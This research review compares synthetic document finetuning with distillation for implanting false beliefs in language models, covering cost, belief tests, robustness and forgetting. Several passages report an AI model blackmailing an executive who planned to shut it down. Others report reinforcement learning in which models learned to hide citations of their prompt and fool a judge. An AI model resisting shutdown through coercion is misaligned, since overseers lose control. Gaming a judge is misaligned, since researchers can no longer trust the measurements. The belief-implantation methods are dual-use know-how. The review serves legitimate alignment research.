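An SDF run starts from a description of several paragraphs. A passage in the experiments by Kujanpää and colleagues averages 1,200 to 1,800 tokens, depending on the source, so it is a reasonable unit for comparing how many tokens each method uses. They don't report the average length of the generated answers, but they capped each one at 512 tokens.

| | SDF, one description | Distillation, one passage |
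|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 40,000 documents | About 150 questions with answers |
| Tokens per example | About 500 | At most 512 in the answer |
| Tokens generated | 20 million | At most 77,000 |
| Passes through the data | 1 | About 10 |
| Tokens that count towards the loss | 20 million | At most 770,000 |

On these figures, SDF generates at least 260 times as much text and trains on at least 26 times as much. The gap in generation costs is probably wider, because Llama-3-8B wrote its own questions and answers, while SDF researchers often pay for a much larger model to write the documents. A revision step that rewrites every document at about the same length doubles the number of tokens generated.

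The table leaves out text that the models read without training on it. On each pass, the teacher reads the passage, the question and the answer, while the student reads the question and the answer. A question and its answer together have at most 768 tokens, so with 1,800-token passages, the total over ten passes is

$$150 \times 10 \times (1{,}800 + 768 + 768) \approx 5 \text{ million tokens}$$

This is still only a quarter of the SDF figure, and it overstates the compute needed because the teacher's share requires no weight updates. A researcher can also store the teacher's probabilities during the first pass, which reduces the total to about 1.5 million. The usual SDF recipe, however, adds a web page for every document.

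Versions of SDF that generate less text narrow the gap considerably. Sutradhar and Roger used 10,000 documents per fact and requested lengths of 110, 280 or 520 words. If the three lengths are equally common, that is about 4 million tokens, so training might take about as much compute as the highest estimate for distillation. For plausible facts, repeating 2,000 documents about twenty times, as Slocum and colleagues did, reduces the text that must be generated to about a million tokens, but training takes the same amount of compute.

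The comparison also involves very different tasks. The passages contained true information that mostly filled gaps in what the models knew, and the models were tested on it directly. The SDF models had to replace an answer they already had, and they faced harder tests, including one that presented the true and false descriptions together. They were also often much larger. Llama 3.3, for example, has 70 billion weights. Nobody has measured how little text each method needs to bring the same model to the same level of belief in the same false fact. Distillation might need far more than 150 questions for the cake claim, or it might stop improving before the model reaches that level.

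### The researcher's time

No study seems to have recorded how many hours either method takes, but the two require different kinds of work. In SDF, most of the effort goes into writing the description and checking the documents, while generating them needs little attention. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* reports using Claude Sonnet 4.6 for most of the generation, through a service that handles requests in bulk. Wang and colleagues have published code that reproduces their main results on Llama 3.3 70B and the GPT models.

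Distillation needs fewer texts, but it needs a teacher that answers as if the false fact were true. Finding one can require comparing many prompts for each fact, as Slocum and colleagues did. Distillation also requires the teacher's probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide, whereas SDF requires only a service that finetunes on text.

Both methods normally need new data and a new training run for every set of facts. This matters more than the cost of a single run to someone who wants to test hundreds of false beliefs, so Sutradhar and Roger try to use one run for many facts.

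### How many of the facts the model learns

For true facts, distillation can transfer nearly everything the teacher gets right. When Kujanpää and colleagues put the correct passage in Llama's prompt, it answered 84% to 98% of the questions correctly, depending on the source. The distilled models reached 91% to 96% of those scores. With 200 generated questions per test question, distilled Llama scored 96.8% on the New York Times questions, compared with 98.1% when the correct article was in the prompt.

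Charakorn and colleagues' distilled models reached only 65% of the prompted model's score with 100 questions per passage. That study used a model with 2 billion weights and a small add-on, while Kujanpää and colleagues mostly used rank-1,024 add-ons, much larger than the rank 64 common in SDF. Capacity may explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it, since distillation with a rank-16 add-on still beat finetuning with a rank-512 one.

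For false facts, the teacher is likely to be the main limit. If the teacher followed the fact as rarely as Sutradhar and Roger's unmodified model did, and distillation transferred 95% of that rate, the student would follow the fact less than 29% of the time. A better prompt would raise this limit.

SDF doesn't have this limit, because the documents state the false fact regardless of what the model being trained believes. Wang and colleagues tried 12 false facts, four in each of three categories, and report that models came to believe all but the most implausible. In a small experiment by Padmanabhan and colleagues, plain finetuning taught false statements more reliably than distillation did. Documents therefore seem safer for egregiously false facts, even though distillation teaches true facts faster.

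The share of facts learned depends on what counts as learning. After SDF on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, Haiku 3.5 used that law to solve a physics problem, but when given both the true and false descriptions, it identified the claim as false. Some studies combine such tests into one score. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* averages three tests for each of its five false facts. A middling average could mean that the model scores moderately on all three tests, or that it passes two and fails the third.

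### Variation between runs

A method that works on average may still fail on a particular run. Kujanpää and colleagues trained each model three times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices made in training. For Llama on the four main sources, the reported uncertainty (two standard errors of the mean) was 0.2 to 1.4 points for distillation and 0.2 to 1.8 for finetuning, so neither method was clearly more consistent.

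On HotpotQA with the larger training sets, the uncertainty was 2.2 to 2.9 points for the three finetuned models and 0.1, 0.2 and 2.5 points for the distilled models. When finetuned Qwen2.5-14B also had retrieved passages in its prompt, its uncertainty rose to 12.1 points. These results suggest that distillation may be more consistent, but three runs are too few to measure the spread well.

These figures are total scores over 1,000 questions, so two runs could both score 90% while missing different facts. That matters to someone who wants to implant one particular claim. Existing work on false facts doesn't show how reliably training implants a single fact. Sutradhar and Roger trained 25 ordinary SDF models, but each learned a different fact, so differences between them could come from the fact or from chance. Until someone repeats such runs on the same fact, a researcher has to test each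 finished model for the intended belief and train again if it is missing.

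## Does the model use the fact and defend it under challenge?

After training, a model may answer "450°F" when asked directly what temperature to bake a cake at, but still write 350°F in a recipe or drop the claim as soon as a user questions it. Slocum and colleagues designed tests for both failures. They ran most of the tests on Llama 3.3 70B with 24 false facts, implanted one at a time, and compared SDF with prompting and direct weight editing. They did not test distillation from a prompted teacher, so what their results mean for distillation depends on how much a student inherits from its teacher.

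### Using the fact in other work

Three tests measure whether the model applies a fact that the question doesn't mention. In a downstream task, the model does work that the fact affects, such as writing code for a smart oven or building a web page with a sample recipe. A causal-implications question is about a direct consequence of the fact. For the cake claim, one such question is about heat safety rules in commercial bakery kitchens. A Fermi estimate is a rough calculation from several guessed quantities. One example is estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run.

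Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, compared each answer with a true and a false description and decided which one it fitted better. It could also call the answer ambiguous, in which case the answer didn't count. The score is therefore

$$\text{belief rate} = \frac{n_{\text{false}}}{n_{\text{false}} + n_{\text{true}}}$$

If 40 answers out of 100 fit the false description, 10 fit the true one and 50 fit neither, the rate is 80%, even though the model used the false fact in only 40 answers. The rules for ambiguous answers also differ between tests. An answer that mentions neither oven temperature counts as true on a causal-implications question but as ambiguous on a Fermi estimate. Comparing two methods on the same test is therefore safer than comparing scores across tests.

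Direct weight editing tries to change a fact without training on text. Slocum and colleagues used AlphaEdit, which looks for a layer that links a subject, such as the best temperature for baking cakes, to an object, such as 350°F. It then changes that layer's weights so that the subject leads to 450°F, while leaving the model's processing of a large sample of Wikipedia text nearly unchanged. This works best when the subject and object are short. A description of several paragraphs has to be split into single sentences, and a sentence like "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" no longer identifies the amendment. Adding that context back made the edits less precise, and making many more edits for each claim didn't reliably help.

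Prompting and SDF both got the model to use the false facts on all three tests, while direct editing mostly failed. On downstream tasks, prompted and document-finetuned models used the facts at a high rate in every category except egregious facts. The high scores on events after the training cutoff are weak evidence that either method worked, because the unmodified model also scored high on them.

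After SDF, the model applied an invented theory, that traders unconsciously follow Fibonacci ratios, to quite different questions. It proposed the theory as part of a fix for a trading algorithm, and cited it when a university committee asked whether finance students should study psychology. The request about the algorithm contained a strong hint, though, because it already mentioned that traders place orders at certain percentage levels. When asked to estimate the tuition income of certain graduate programmes, the SDF model answered $66 million, the prompted model $23 million and the edited model $23.4 million. Of the last two, only the prompted model mentioned the theory. The estimate alone doesn't show what a model believes, so the judge has to rely on the reasons the model gives.

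Models trained only on English documents gave the false answers just as often when the questions were in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean.

Other experiments found less transfer from documents. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* used SDF with documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The documents changed the models' sentiment on directly related questions, but not their behaviour on downstream tasks or loosely related questions. Training on politically liberal or conservative conversations did affect a downstream test of gender bias. Attitudes may spread differently from a fact like an oven temperature, but these results are consistent with Apollo Research's experience that a model can recall an implanted fact when a user asks for it and still ignore it in the middle of a task.

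### Holding on to the fact under pressure

Slocum and colleagues used three tests of whether the model defends an implanted fact. In the first, they told the model in the system prompt that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In the second, the model had to find what was false in a passage that stated the implanted fact. In the third, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the fact over four turns of conversation, pointing out contradictions. The table summarises these results and those on whether the model uses the fact.

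| Test | Prompting | Direct editing | SDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the fact in a task | Often, except for egregious facts | Rarely | Often, except for egregious facts |
| Reasoning about consequences | Often | Rarely | Often |
| Warning about false finetuning | Belief falls substantially | Little belief | Belief falls slightly |
| Finding the falsehood in a passage | Often rejects the fact | Little belief | Usually misses it, except for the least plausible facts |
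| Debate with another model | Often abandons the fact | Little belief | Usually keeps the fact, less reliably if egregious |

One of the false facts is that Kansas voters approved a constitutional amendment removing abortion rights in August 2022, when they actually rejected it. When the system prompt warned of a false belief, the prompted model gave the real result, while the document-finetuned model repeated the false one, including the invented vote share. When asked to find the error in a passage that stated the false result, the document-finetuned model questioned a side detail about a six-week abortion ban and still concluded that the amendment had passed.

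The debate may be an easier test than it sounds. In the published Kansas example, the opponent attacked the story's consistency, for instance by asking how such a narrow vote could change the law so quickly, but didn't tell the document-finetuned model the real result. The model answered with more details from the description, such as high turnout in rural counties. The prompted model faced similar arguments and finally conceded that its story was "indeed problematic", though it didn't entirely abandon the claim.

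SDF is still weak on egregious facts. Models that used an inverse cube law of gravity in physics problems could still identify it as false in a passage. When Slocum and colleagues showed a model the full true and false descriptions side by side, neither prompting nor SDF produced much belief in the egregious facts. The researchers also measured, before training, how much probability the model gave to each fact's false option in two-choice questions. This probability explained about 60% of the variation between facts on most of their tests, and it predicted success better than asking the model to rate each fact's plausibility.

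More thinking didn't help models recover the truth. Slocum and colleagues implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B, a model that can reason at length before answering, and told it to think critically. They varied the number of reasoning steps, the depth of analysis, the imagined time available and the exact number of reasoning tokens. None of these changes consistently reduced belief up to about 1,200 tokens, after which the model mainly repeated itself. On the cake claim, it noted that 350°F was common advice but still chose 450°F. It changed its position while reasoning at most about 10% of the time. However, developers may not have trained current models to question their own beliefs, so future models could do better.

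Document-finetuned models kept the implanted belief when told facts about the world that contradicted it, often replying that the matter was nuanced. But their belief fell substantially when a simulated web search returned the full true description. The unmodified model was about as easily swayed in the other direction, accepting a false description from the same search tool for most kinds of fact. The drop may therefore reflect models' trust in search results rather than a weak hold on the implanted fact. It still matters in practice because an agent with web access could quickly come across the truth.

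### What a distilled student might inherit

The prompted Llama in these tests is the kind of model that would be the teacher in distillation. It uses the false fact in related tasks but often abandons it when challenged. Prompted models also tend to name the prompt as their source, as Sutradhar and Roger found. A student trained to match such a teacher could learn both behaviors.

Whether the model uses the fact and defends it under challenge depends on which conversations the training covers. If users object in some of them, a student that matches its teacher will learn to back down when the teacher does. If the training data contains no objections, the loss doesn't determine how the student responds to them.

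The student could plausibly do better than its teacher. A prompted model that has to answer from common sense can ignore its prompt and answer from its weights. A distilled student has no description to ignore, and training has already made the old answer less likely. The student also has no source to name, so if it says "according to the provided facts", it is repeating a phrase that no longer refers to anything.

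But the old answer may survive in the weights, because training on ordinary questions only has to suppress it in that setting. Alternatively, training may make the student behave as though the description were in its prompt, including when somebody argues with it, because the student starts with the same weights as its teacher and differs only in lacking the description. Nobody seems to have tested which of these happens when a distilled student faces these challenges.

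A researcher can deal with the citing more easily, though discarding the teacher's answers that mention the prompt isn't quite enough. With soft targets, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities as well as its text. Even if the sampled answer begins with "Preheat", the teacher might have put 40% on "According" as the first word, and the student will move towards that 40%. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss, as Shenfeld and colleagues did for phrases like "Based on the text", should help with this, but not with references to the prompt later in the answer.

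Resistance to challenge is harder to improve, since the teacher needs a more convincing prompt. Slocum and colleagues compared three kinds of prompt. The best of 20 specially written prompts worked best, followed by a prompt with the description and 20 sample exchanges, eight of them about the false fact. Pasting in the description alone, the obvious way to set up a teacher, worked worst. Using an SDF model with the best prompt as the teacher isn't a reliable fix either, because it helped slightly with some plausible facts but significantly reduced belief in egregious ones.

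### Training on generated conversations

The closest published test of distillation's approach uses conversations instead of documents. Slocum and colleagues used a variant of their pipeline to generate conversations between a user and an assistant. Training on these worked as well as training on documents when the loss covered both the user's and the assistant's text, but produced weaker belief when it covered only the assistant's text, which is the usual practice for training chat models.

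This is a mild concern for distillation, where the loss also covers only the answer. The reason for the difference isn't clear. The users' messages may have contained useful information about the fact, and masking them also leaves the model less text to learn from. Slocum and colleagues also trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models on conversations, presumably with a loss on the assistant's replies only, since OpenAI's service had worked that way for Wang and colleagues. These models believed the false facts strongly, and the largest believed them most, which suggests that the limitation isn't serious.

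Distillation differs from this experiment in other ways that could matter more. The generator had instructions to reinforce the fact, so the assistant in its text described 450°F as the definitive standard. A prompted teacher may sound much less certain, but its soft targets contain more information than the text of a generated reply.

Another version of the experiment seems directly relevant to teachers that only pretend to believe a fact. Slocum and colleagues began each training conversation with a system prompt that said the facts were false and told the model to pretend they were true. When they removed the prompt after training, the model no longer showed the belief. They suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers. Merely labelling the conversations as false reduced belief only in egregious facts.

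The pretending result doesn't show that distillation would fail in the same way, because the model being trained could see the instruction to pretend. It could learn to give the false answer only when that instruction was present. A distilled student never sees its teacher's prompt, so it can't make its answer depend on the prompt and has to change how it answers ordinary questions. The student may still pick up signs of pretence, such as hedges or references to a hypothetical world, if the teacher's answers contain them.

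Sutradhar and Roger also tried distilling from SDF models, which already had the false facts in their weights. They trained one student on these teachers' reasoning and answers, with the relevant fact in the student's prompt. The student's belief rate came close to that of the separate SDF models, so distillation can pass on much of the behaviour of a model that has learned a fact from documents. The method costs more than SDF alone because every teacher needs its own SDF run, and they abandoned it because making many consistent teachers was difficult and expensive.

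The kind of training answer also matters. In the same project, short question-and-answer examples consistent with the false fact didn't improve the model's belief in it. The researchers say the model failed to use the facts in downstream tasks because these examples contained no reasoning. A distillation dataset of only quiz questions could have the same weakness.

### One model for thousands of facts

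In prompt-conditioned SDF, Sutradhar and Roger's main method, each training example begins with a system prompt containing one false fact between two tags, followed by a document that takes the fact for granted. The loss covers only the document. The model sees many such pairs, so it can learn a general rule that whatever appears between the tags is ordinary background knowledge. To test the rule, the researchers put a new fact between the tags and used the model as a normal chatbot.

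Their main model, based on Qwen3-8B, trained on about 497,000 documents covering 1,025 facts. Some of the facts were true, so that the tags wouldn't simply indicate a falsehood. They also trained it on about 29,000 conversations, many with empty tags, no tags or an irrelevant fact, using the original model's answers as targets. Without these conversations, the model often went along with false facts even when its prompt didn't contain them.

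The score differs from the one Slocum and colleagues use. A response counts as belief only if it follows the fact and doesn't cite the prompt in the answer or the reasoning before it. The total includes ambiguous responses. In the earlier example of 100 answers, the belief rate would be at most 40%, compared with 80% on Slocum and colleagues' score.

On simple questions about facts that the model hadn't trained on, the belief rate rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. Most of the gain came from the first 100 facts, and each tenfold increase after that added about 0.1. An appendix gives lower figures for answers that don't cite the prompt, about 0.54 after 100 facts and 0.76 after 4,000, so the main figures may include some answers that do cite it.

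The unseen facts came from the same generator as the training facts, so they may have been unusually easy. The researchers also tested false claims written by people for a fact-checking dataset, and altered facts about well-known people and things. On these, belief without citing rose from about 0.16 after training on 100 facts to about 0.6 after training on 4,000. The model had evidently learned something general, but it needed more training facts before it could apply this to facts from other sources.

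The model came close to SDF models that had each trained on a single fact when tested on that fact's causal implications and on Fermi estimates, except for events after the training cutoff. It often attributed those events to its prompt, perhaps because it had no other knowledge of them. It also cited the prompt much more often on practical tasks.

It was less resistant to challenge. Some questions assumed the true fact. For example, to challenge the claim that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, a user asked which ferries have the best views of the skyline, since the city is on the Atlantic coast. Models trained on documents about a single fact kept to the false version more often in every category.

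In another test, a user asked whether the claim was accurate, then said that reliable sources contradicted it, and finally told the model to correct itself. The original model kept asserting the false fact in 0.6% of conversations, and the prompt-conditioned model did so in 47%, which was still below ordinary SDF. Egregious and after-cutoff facts were again the hardest.

This suggests that models tend to abandon facts in their prompts partly because of how they were trained. A researcher might therefore make a better teacher for distillation by training a model to treat tagged facts as its own knowledge. The teacher's answers could then be distilled into a student without the tags. The student's training data would probably contain fewer references to a prompt and more examples of the teacher defending the facts when challenged, though nobody seems to have tried this.

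Larger models may be harder to train in this way. After training on 1,000 or 4,000 facts, Qwen3.6-27B followed the fact at a rate of about 0.9. But the rate of following it without citing the prompt stayed at or below 0.2, which Sutradhar and Roger take as a sign that the model was mostly just following the tag.

### Rewarding the model for not citing its prompt

To make the model cite the prompt less often, Sutradhar and Roger added reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. A language model judged each full response, including the reasoning. The reward was 1 if the response treated the fact as true and never named the prompt as its source, and 0 otherwise. After this training, the model cited the prompt less often on new facts and new kinds of questions, and its belief rate matched that of ordinary SDF on some tests.

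Unfortunately, the reward is almost the same as the belief score. Before this training, a model that didn't mention its prompt gave some evidence that it was treating the fact as its own knowledge. How strong the evidence is depends on the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{no citation} \mid \text{treats the fact as knowledge})}{P(\text{no citation} \mid \text{merely follows the prompt})}$$

Suppose a model that treats the fact as knowledge omits the citation 95% of the time, and a model that only follows its prompt omits it 10% of the time. The ratio is 9.5, so a missing citation is evidence that the model treats the fact as knowledge. Reinforcement learning rewards both kinds of model for omitting the citation. If this raises the second figure to 90%, the ratio falls close to 1, and a missing citation is almost no evidence.

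The score was misleading in some of the failed runs. In one, the model's reasoning shrank to almost nothing, yet the belief rate was a perfect 1.0. In another, the reward gave credit for indirect references to the prompt. The rate of following the facts reached 0.95, but between 78% and 93% of those answers still cited the prompt on direct questions. Also, 17% of the responses that passed one version of the reward didn't show genuine belief.

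The judge can also miss a citation. In one published example, about the claim that Mark Zuckerberg invented Python, the model's reasoning includes the words "as per the given account", yet the judge counted the response as belief without citation. The question had referred to "this account", so the phrase may not refer to the prompt, but it hardly reads like recall of a learned fact.

Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge the problem, so they also tested the model on questions unlike those used in the reward and examined its internal activations. Reinforcement learning raised the share of conversations in which the model stood by the fact after two objections from 47% to 55%. The judge in that test scored only the model's final position, so hiding citations can't by itself explain the rise. But the reward also favoured going along with the fact, so the model may have learned to follow its prompt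 more closely rather than to believe the fact more strongly. Its score fell slightly on questions that assumed the true fact.

### Belief or role-play?

Even without reinforcement learning, a sceptic can object that these tests measure only how well a model pretends. In the Alignment Forum experiment with the honey claim, a model instructed to pretend passed several tests of belief. SDF might similarly teach a model to play a character who bakes cakes at 450°F, while the model retains the true fact and would use it in a situation the researchers didn't think of.

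Slocum and colleagues tried to answer this by testing a model that was certainly pretending, the original Llama given the false description and told to answer as if it were true. It did well on direct and two-choice questions, but badly when instructed to scrutinise its own reasoning. The document-finetuned model's belief barely changed under similar instructions. Slocum and colleagues conclude that prompting doesn't really change what a model believes, while SDF can produce beliefs that persist on reflection.

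The pretending model in the honey experiment withstood similar instructions, which weakens this reply. The two experiments used different facts and wording, and a model told to stay in character may treat a request for scrutiny as part of the role-play. Scrutiny therefore reveals some pretending models but not all.

In their other test, Slocum and colleagues created situations in which giving the false answer would cause real harm, so that pretending to believe it conflicted with the model's training to avoid harm. The pretending model then gave the false answer much less often than the document-finetuned model did, for subtle facts and for events before the training cutoff. This is better evidence of belief, since a model that could use the true answer would have good reason to give it. They report no such difference for egregious facts, where the evidence for belief was already weakest.

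The experiment with pretend conversations also supports them. When training taught the model to play a role, the model stopped giving the false answers once the instruction was removed, but SDF models give them without any such instruction. Giving models an explanation of SDF didn't weaken the belief either. Slocum and colleagues trained one set of models on paraphrases of a blog post explaining SDF before implanting the facts, and put the post in the prompt of another set that already had the facts.

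None of this rules out that the model is always playing a role. For a fact about cakes, the distinction between role-play and belief makes little practical difference if the model gives the false answer in every setting, including when the truth would prevent harm. It matters more for facts about the model's own situation, where researchers want to know what the model would do if it believed them. Sutradhar and Roger don't claim that their model believes such facts. They told their 27-billion-weight model that a simulated office was a real deployment, then checked whether it would blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. It did so in 8 of 120 trials with the fact between the tags and in 13 of 120 without it, which is not a clear difference. Even a clear difference could have come from a model that merely went along with its prompt.

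## What else does each method change in the model?

Training on a new fact adjusts weights that the model also uses for other tasks. A model trained on the claim that cakes should be baked at 450°F may get worse at arithmetic or following instructions, or start mentioning ovens in unrelated conversations. Researchers call the loss of existing abilities forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting when it is severe.

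### Why unlikely text may do more damage

*MIXSD* (2026) attributes much of this forgetting to the wording of the training text. Next-token prediction changes a model most through words to which the model gives a low probability, and many words have a low probability only because somebody else wrote the text. Suppose the model would begin an answer with "Preheat the oven to", but the training text begins with "Master bakers concur that". The second opening contains nothing about the temperature, but it still produces large updates, which may disrupt things the model already does well.

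If this explanation is right, texts with a higher average loss per token before training should do more damage. The safest training text would then be what the model would have written anyway, changed only where the fact requires it. Prompted-teacher distillation comes close to this when the teacher is the same model with a description in its prompt. In SDF, a different model usually writes the documents.

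### Mixing the answers of two copies

*MIXSD* builds each training answer from two copies of the original model. One copy's prompt contains the question and the correct answer, and the other's contains only the question. At each position, the next token comes from the question-only copy with probability λ and from the other copy otherwise, and both copies condition on the text so far. The model then trains on the finished answer by ordinary next-token prediction.

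For the cake question, both copies would probably write "Preheat the oven to", so it doesn't matter which one supplies those words. They differ at the number, where the informed copy writes "450" and the uninformed one writes "350". With λ = 0.5, about half of the attempts would get the number wrong. The researchers therefore check each finished answer automatically, retry up to ten times, and discard the example if every attempt fails. When λ is 0, the method amounts to finetuning on a prompted teacher's answers.

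They tested this on an invented world with ten each of five kinds of things, such as people, places and organisations, connected by random relations such as who employs whom. They trained the models for 20 passes on questions and answers about these relations, then tested them on five general benchmarks covering maths, programming and general knowledge. For comparison, they also ran on-policy self-distillation, in which the student wrote eight answers to each question and was trained to match a teacher that had the correct answer in its prompt. The table gives the percentage of invented facts learned, followed by the average benchmark score.

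| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0 / 56.5 | 0 / 82.6 | 0 / 72.2 |
| Finetuning on fixed answers | 99 / 14.3 | 100 / 43.2 | 100 / 46.1 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 99 / 5.1 | 100 / 60.6 | 99 / 61.8 |
| MixSD, λ = 0 | 96 / 8.6 | 99 / 76.4 | 100 / 66.7 |
| MixSD, λ = 0.5 | 97 / 40.3 | 89 / 77.5 | 97 / 72.4 |

On the 8B model, MixSD with λ = 0.5 taught nearly all the facts with no measurable loss of general ability. On the two larger models, most of the protection against such loss came from using the informed copy's own answers, before any mixing. On the smallest model, only the mixing helped.

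Self-distillation did worse than finetuning on that smallest model, so targets drawn from the model itself don't always prevent forgetting. The invented names may be part of the reason, since a student that almost never writes such names may need much larger changes to its weights before it starts to. When the task was to learn invented arithmetic rules instead, the same model kept an average of 42.8 after self-distillation and only 3.2 after finetuning.

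These figures are weak direct evidence about SDF, because the finetuning baseline used short answers instead of documents. A model trained on one-line answers can stop working through problems, a habit that documents wouldn't teach. After finetuning on the invented facts, Qwen3-1.7B answered competition maths questions with little or no reasoning 96% of the time. Qwen3-8B dropped from 91.8 to 29.3 on school maths problems but only from 86.6 to 81.7 on programming.

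Length also complicates the explanation about unlikely text. Qwen3-8B had given a probability below 0.034% to almost the same number of tokens in the fixed answers (1,027) as in the MixSD answers at λ = 0.3 (959). These tokens made up 42% of the fixed answers but 5% of the MixSD answers, because the MixSD answers were about seven times as long. Either the familiar wording or the practice at writing fuller answers may have protected the model. Short answers can't fully explain the damage, though, because the fixed answers for the arithmetic rules spelled out every step, and finetuning on them still lowered the 4B model's average from 82.6 to 16.6.

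### Replacing what the model already knows

Facts about invented names don't replace an answer the model already had, so the researchers also trained the models on 100 edited facts that contradicted their earlier training. This test is closer to the cake claim. With finetuning, Qwen3-8B learned all 100 facts and then averaged 39.4 on the general benchmarks. With MixSD at λ = 0.3, it learned 99% of them and averaged 70.0. At λ = 0 it learned only 78%, so mixing helped the model learn the new facts as well as retain its general abilities. These percentages come from the training questions themselves, so they don't show whether the model would use or defend the new answers.

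MixSD can also leave the model with far fewer of the new facts. After one pass through 4,326 obscure but real questions, Qwen3-8B answered 16.8% correctly with ordinary finetuning and 9.3% with MixSD at λ = 0.5. Its general average was 30.4 after finetuning and 70.0 after MixSD. A researcher who wants to implant one fact firmly might reasonably prefer a method that teaches the fact better, even if the model forgets more.

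### How far the weights move, and where

A natural guess is that training causes more forgetting when it changes the weights more. *MIXSD* reports that the choice of weights seems to matter more than the size of the change. The researchers estimated a sensitivity $F_i$ for each weight, which measures how strongly a small change to it affects the original model's predictions on the general benchmarks. If training changes weight *i* by $\Delta_i$ and the model has *d* weights, the ratio they use is

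$$R = \frac{\sum_i F_i \Delta_i^2 \,\big/\, \sum_i \Delta_i^2}{\sum_i F_i \,/\, d}$$

The numerator is the average sensitivity of the changed weights, with larger changes counting more, and the denominator is the average sensitivity of all the weights. In a model with two weights whose sensitivities are 9 and 1, changing only the more sensitive one gives 9/5 = 1.8, and changing only the other gives 1/5 = 0.2.

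Within each model size, *R* correlated with the amount of forgetting at 0.56 to 0.82, while the total size of the change correlated at only 0.02 to 0.34. The failure of self-distillation on Qwen3-1.7B was an exception. Its *R* of 0.49 was the lowest of the methods compared on those facts, but it caused the most forgetting. The sum of its squared weight changes was about twenty times that of finetuning. Very large changes can evidently do harm even when they mostly avoid sensitive weights, so a low *R* alone doesn't show that a training method is safe.

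### Distilling a document into itself

A study that does use documents is *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*. Its method, DiSC (Distillation via Split Contexts), needs no generated questions or answers. It picks five sentences from a document, four at random and always the last one. For each, the teacher reads everything that comes before the sentence, while the student sees the sentence alone. With $s_i$ for the *i*-th sentence and *I* for the chosen set, the loss is

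$$L = \frac{1}{|I|} \sum_{i \in I} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(s_i \mid s_1, \ldots, s_{i-1}) \,\big\|\, Q(s_i)\big)$$

Here each divergence covers all the tokens in the sentence. If a news article opens by saying that bakers have switched to 450°F and later describes scorched cake tins, the teacher predicts the scorching and the student doesn't. Training the student to match the teacher puts the content of the opening into the student's weights. The teacher produces all five sets of predictions in one pass over each document, which keeps the compute low.

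One of the two test collections has 5,000 invented news-style passages about changes to real-world facts. The multiple-choice questions include the outdated fact as a wrong option, which the models often chose before this training. The researchers trained on these passages with both DiSC and ordinary next-token prediction, so the study is a partial exception to the lack of direct comparisons on false facts. It is only partial because the finetuned model saw each passage once, whereas SDF uses thousands of varied documents per fact, and because DiSC's teacher had a news article in its context instead of a description written to be convincing.

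The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in percent.

| Training | New facts | Following instructions | Maths | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 15.5 | 80.7 | 49.9 | 78.7 |
| Document finetuning, tuned for learning | 40.9 | 65.8 | 24.5 | 69.5 |
| Document finetuning with LoRA | 35.6 | 75.9 | 43.5 | 78.7 |
| Document finetuning, limited forgetting | 36.3 | 76.7 | 45.2 | 81.7 |
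| DiSC, limited forgetting | 44.2 | 77.7 | 44.3 | 76.2 |

For the two rows with limited forgetting, the researchers tried ten learning rates, which set the size of each adjustment to the weights. They kept the one with which the model learned the most facts without losing more than about five points on any of the three abilities.

Much of the damage from finetuning came from the high learning rate. Smaller adjustments restored most of the lost ability and reduced learning by less than five points. At a similar level of forgetting, the model learned eight points more with DiSC than with finetuning. The other three models also learned more with DiSC, by 4 to 11 points. LoRA reduced both forgetting and learning, which matters for SDF because it normally uses LoRA.

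On the second collection, of biomedical articles, DiSC scored 1 to 9 points higher than finetuning under the same limit. The collection has only 209 test questions, so a 1-point lead amounts to about two questions.

A further experiment suggests that unfamiliar wording is not the main problem. Each model rewrote the documents in its own words before being finetuned on them. Qwen2.5-7B then scored 63.9 on following instructions, compared with 65.8 after training on the originals, and Qwen3-8B scored 49.9, compared with 75.5. The loss was still next-token prediction, which trains on every word of a document and not only where the new information changes the model's predictions. That difference could explain why DiSC did better, although no experiment in the paper isolates it.

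### Chat models that don't stop

Document finetuning did the most damage to instruction following, maths and programming. The models had also gained most in these abilities during post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Llama 3.1 8B scored 15.6 on instruction following after pretraining, 85.3 after post-training, and 68.1 after finetuning on the invented news. Across seven benchmarks, the gain from post-training correlated with the later loss at 0.83 to 0.98 for three of the four models, and at 0.56 for Qwen3-8B.

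Some scores improved, which fits this pattern. On a set of reasoning tasks called Big-Bench Hard, Qwen3-8B scored 56.5 after pretraining but only 47.4 as a chat model. Finetuning the chat model on the news raised its score to 53.9. Training a chat model on documents seems to move it part of the way back to being a text predictor.

Apollo Research found that its document-finetuned chat models sometimes failed to end a response. These responses usually began normally, but where the model should have produced its end-of-turn token, it produced random tokens or text that resembled a web document. This happened between 2% and 10% of the time for gpt-oss-120b and close to 0% for Kimi K2.5, another open model. The SDF models that Apollo tested on instruction following and general knowledge also scored lower than before.

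The team suspected that the models were unlearning the end token because the documents aren't formatted as chats. Adding end tokens to the documents wasn't enough to fix the problem. Apollo found other remedies that worked, but left them out of its experiments so that it could attribute any change in behaviour to SDF alone.

A more thorough remedy is to train on the documents before the model is trained as an assistant. Another team did this with Nemotron 3 120B and reports that the resulting model acts on the implanted facts and is as capable as one that never saw the documents. However, the researcher has to do the assistant training as well, and repeat it for each new set of facts. The method also requires a version of the model from before post-training, which OpenAI hasn't released for the gpt-oss models.

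Another option that takes less compute is replay, which mixes in data similar to the original training data. The ordinary web text in many SDF recipes helps keep the fact out of unrelated answers, but it may also act as replay, so leaving it out may have increased the forgetting in Apollo's experiments. Web text seems less likely to protect what a model learned as an assistant. Conversations containing the original model's own answers would be a more natural choice for that.

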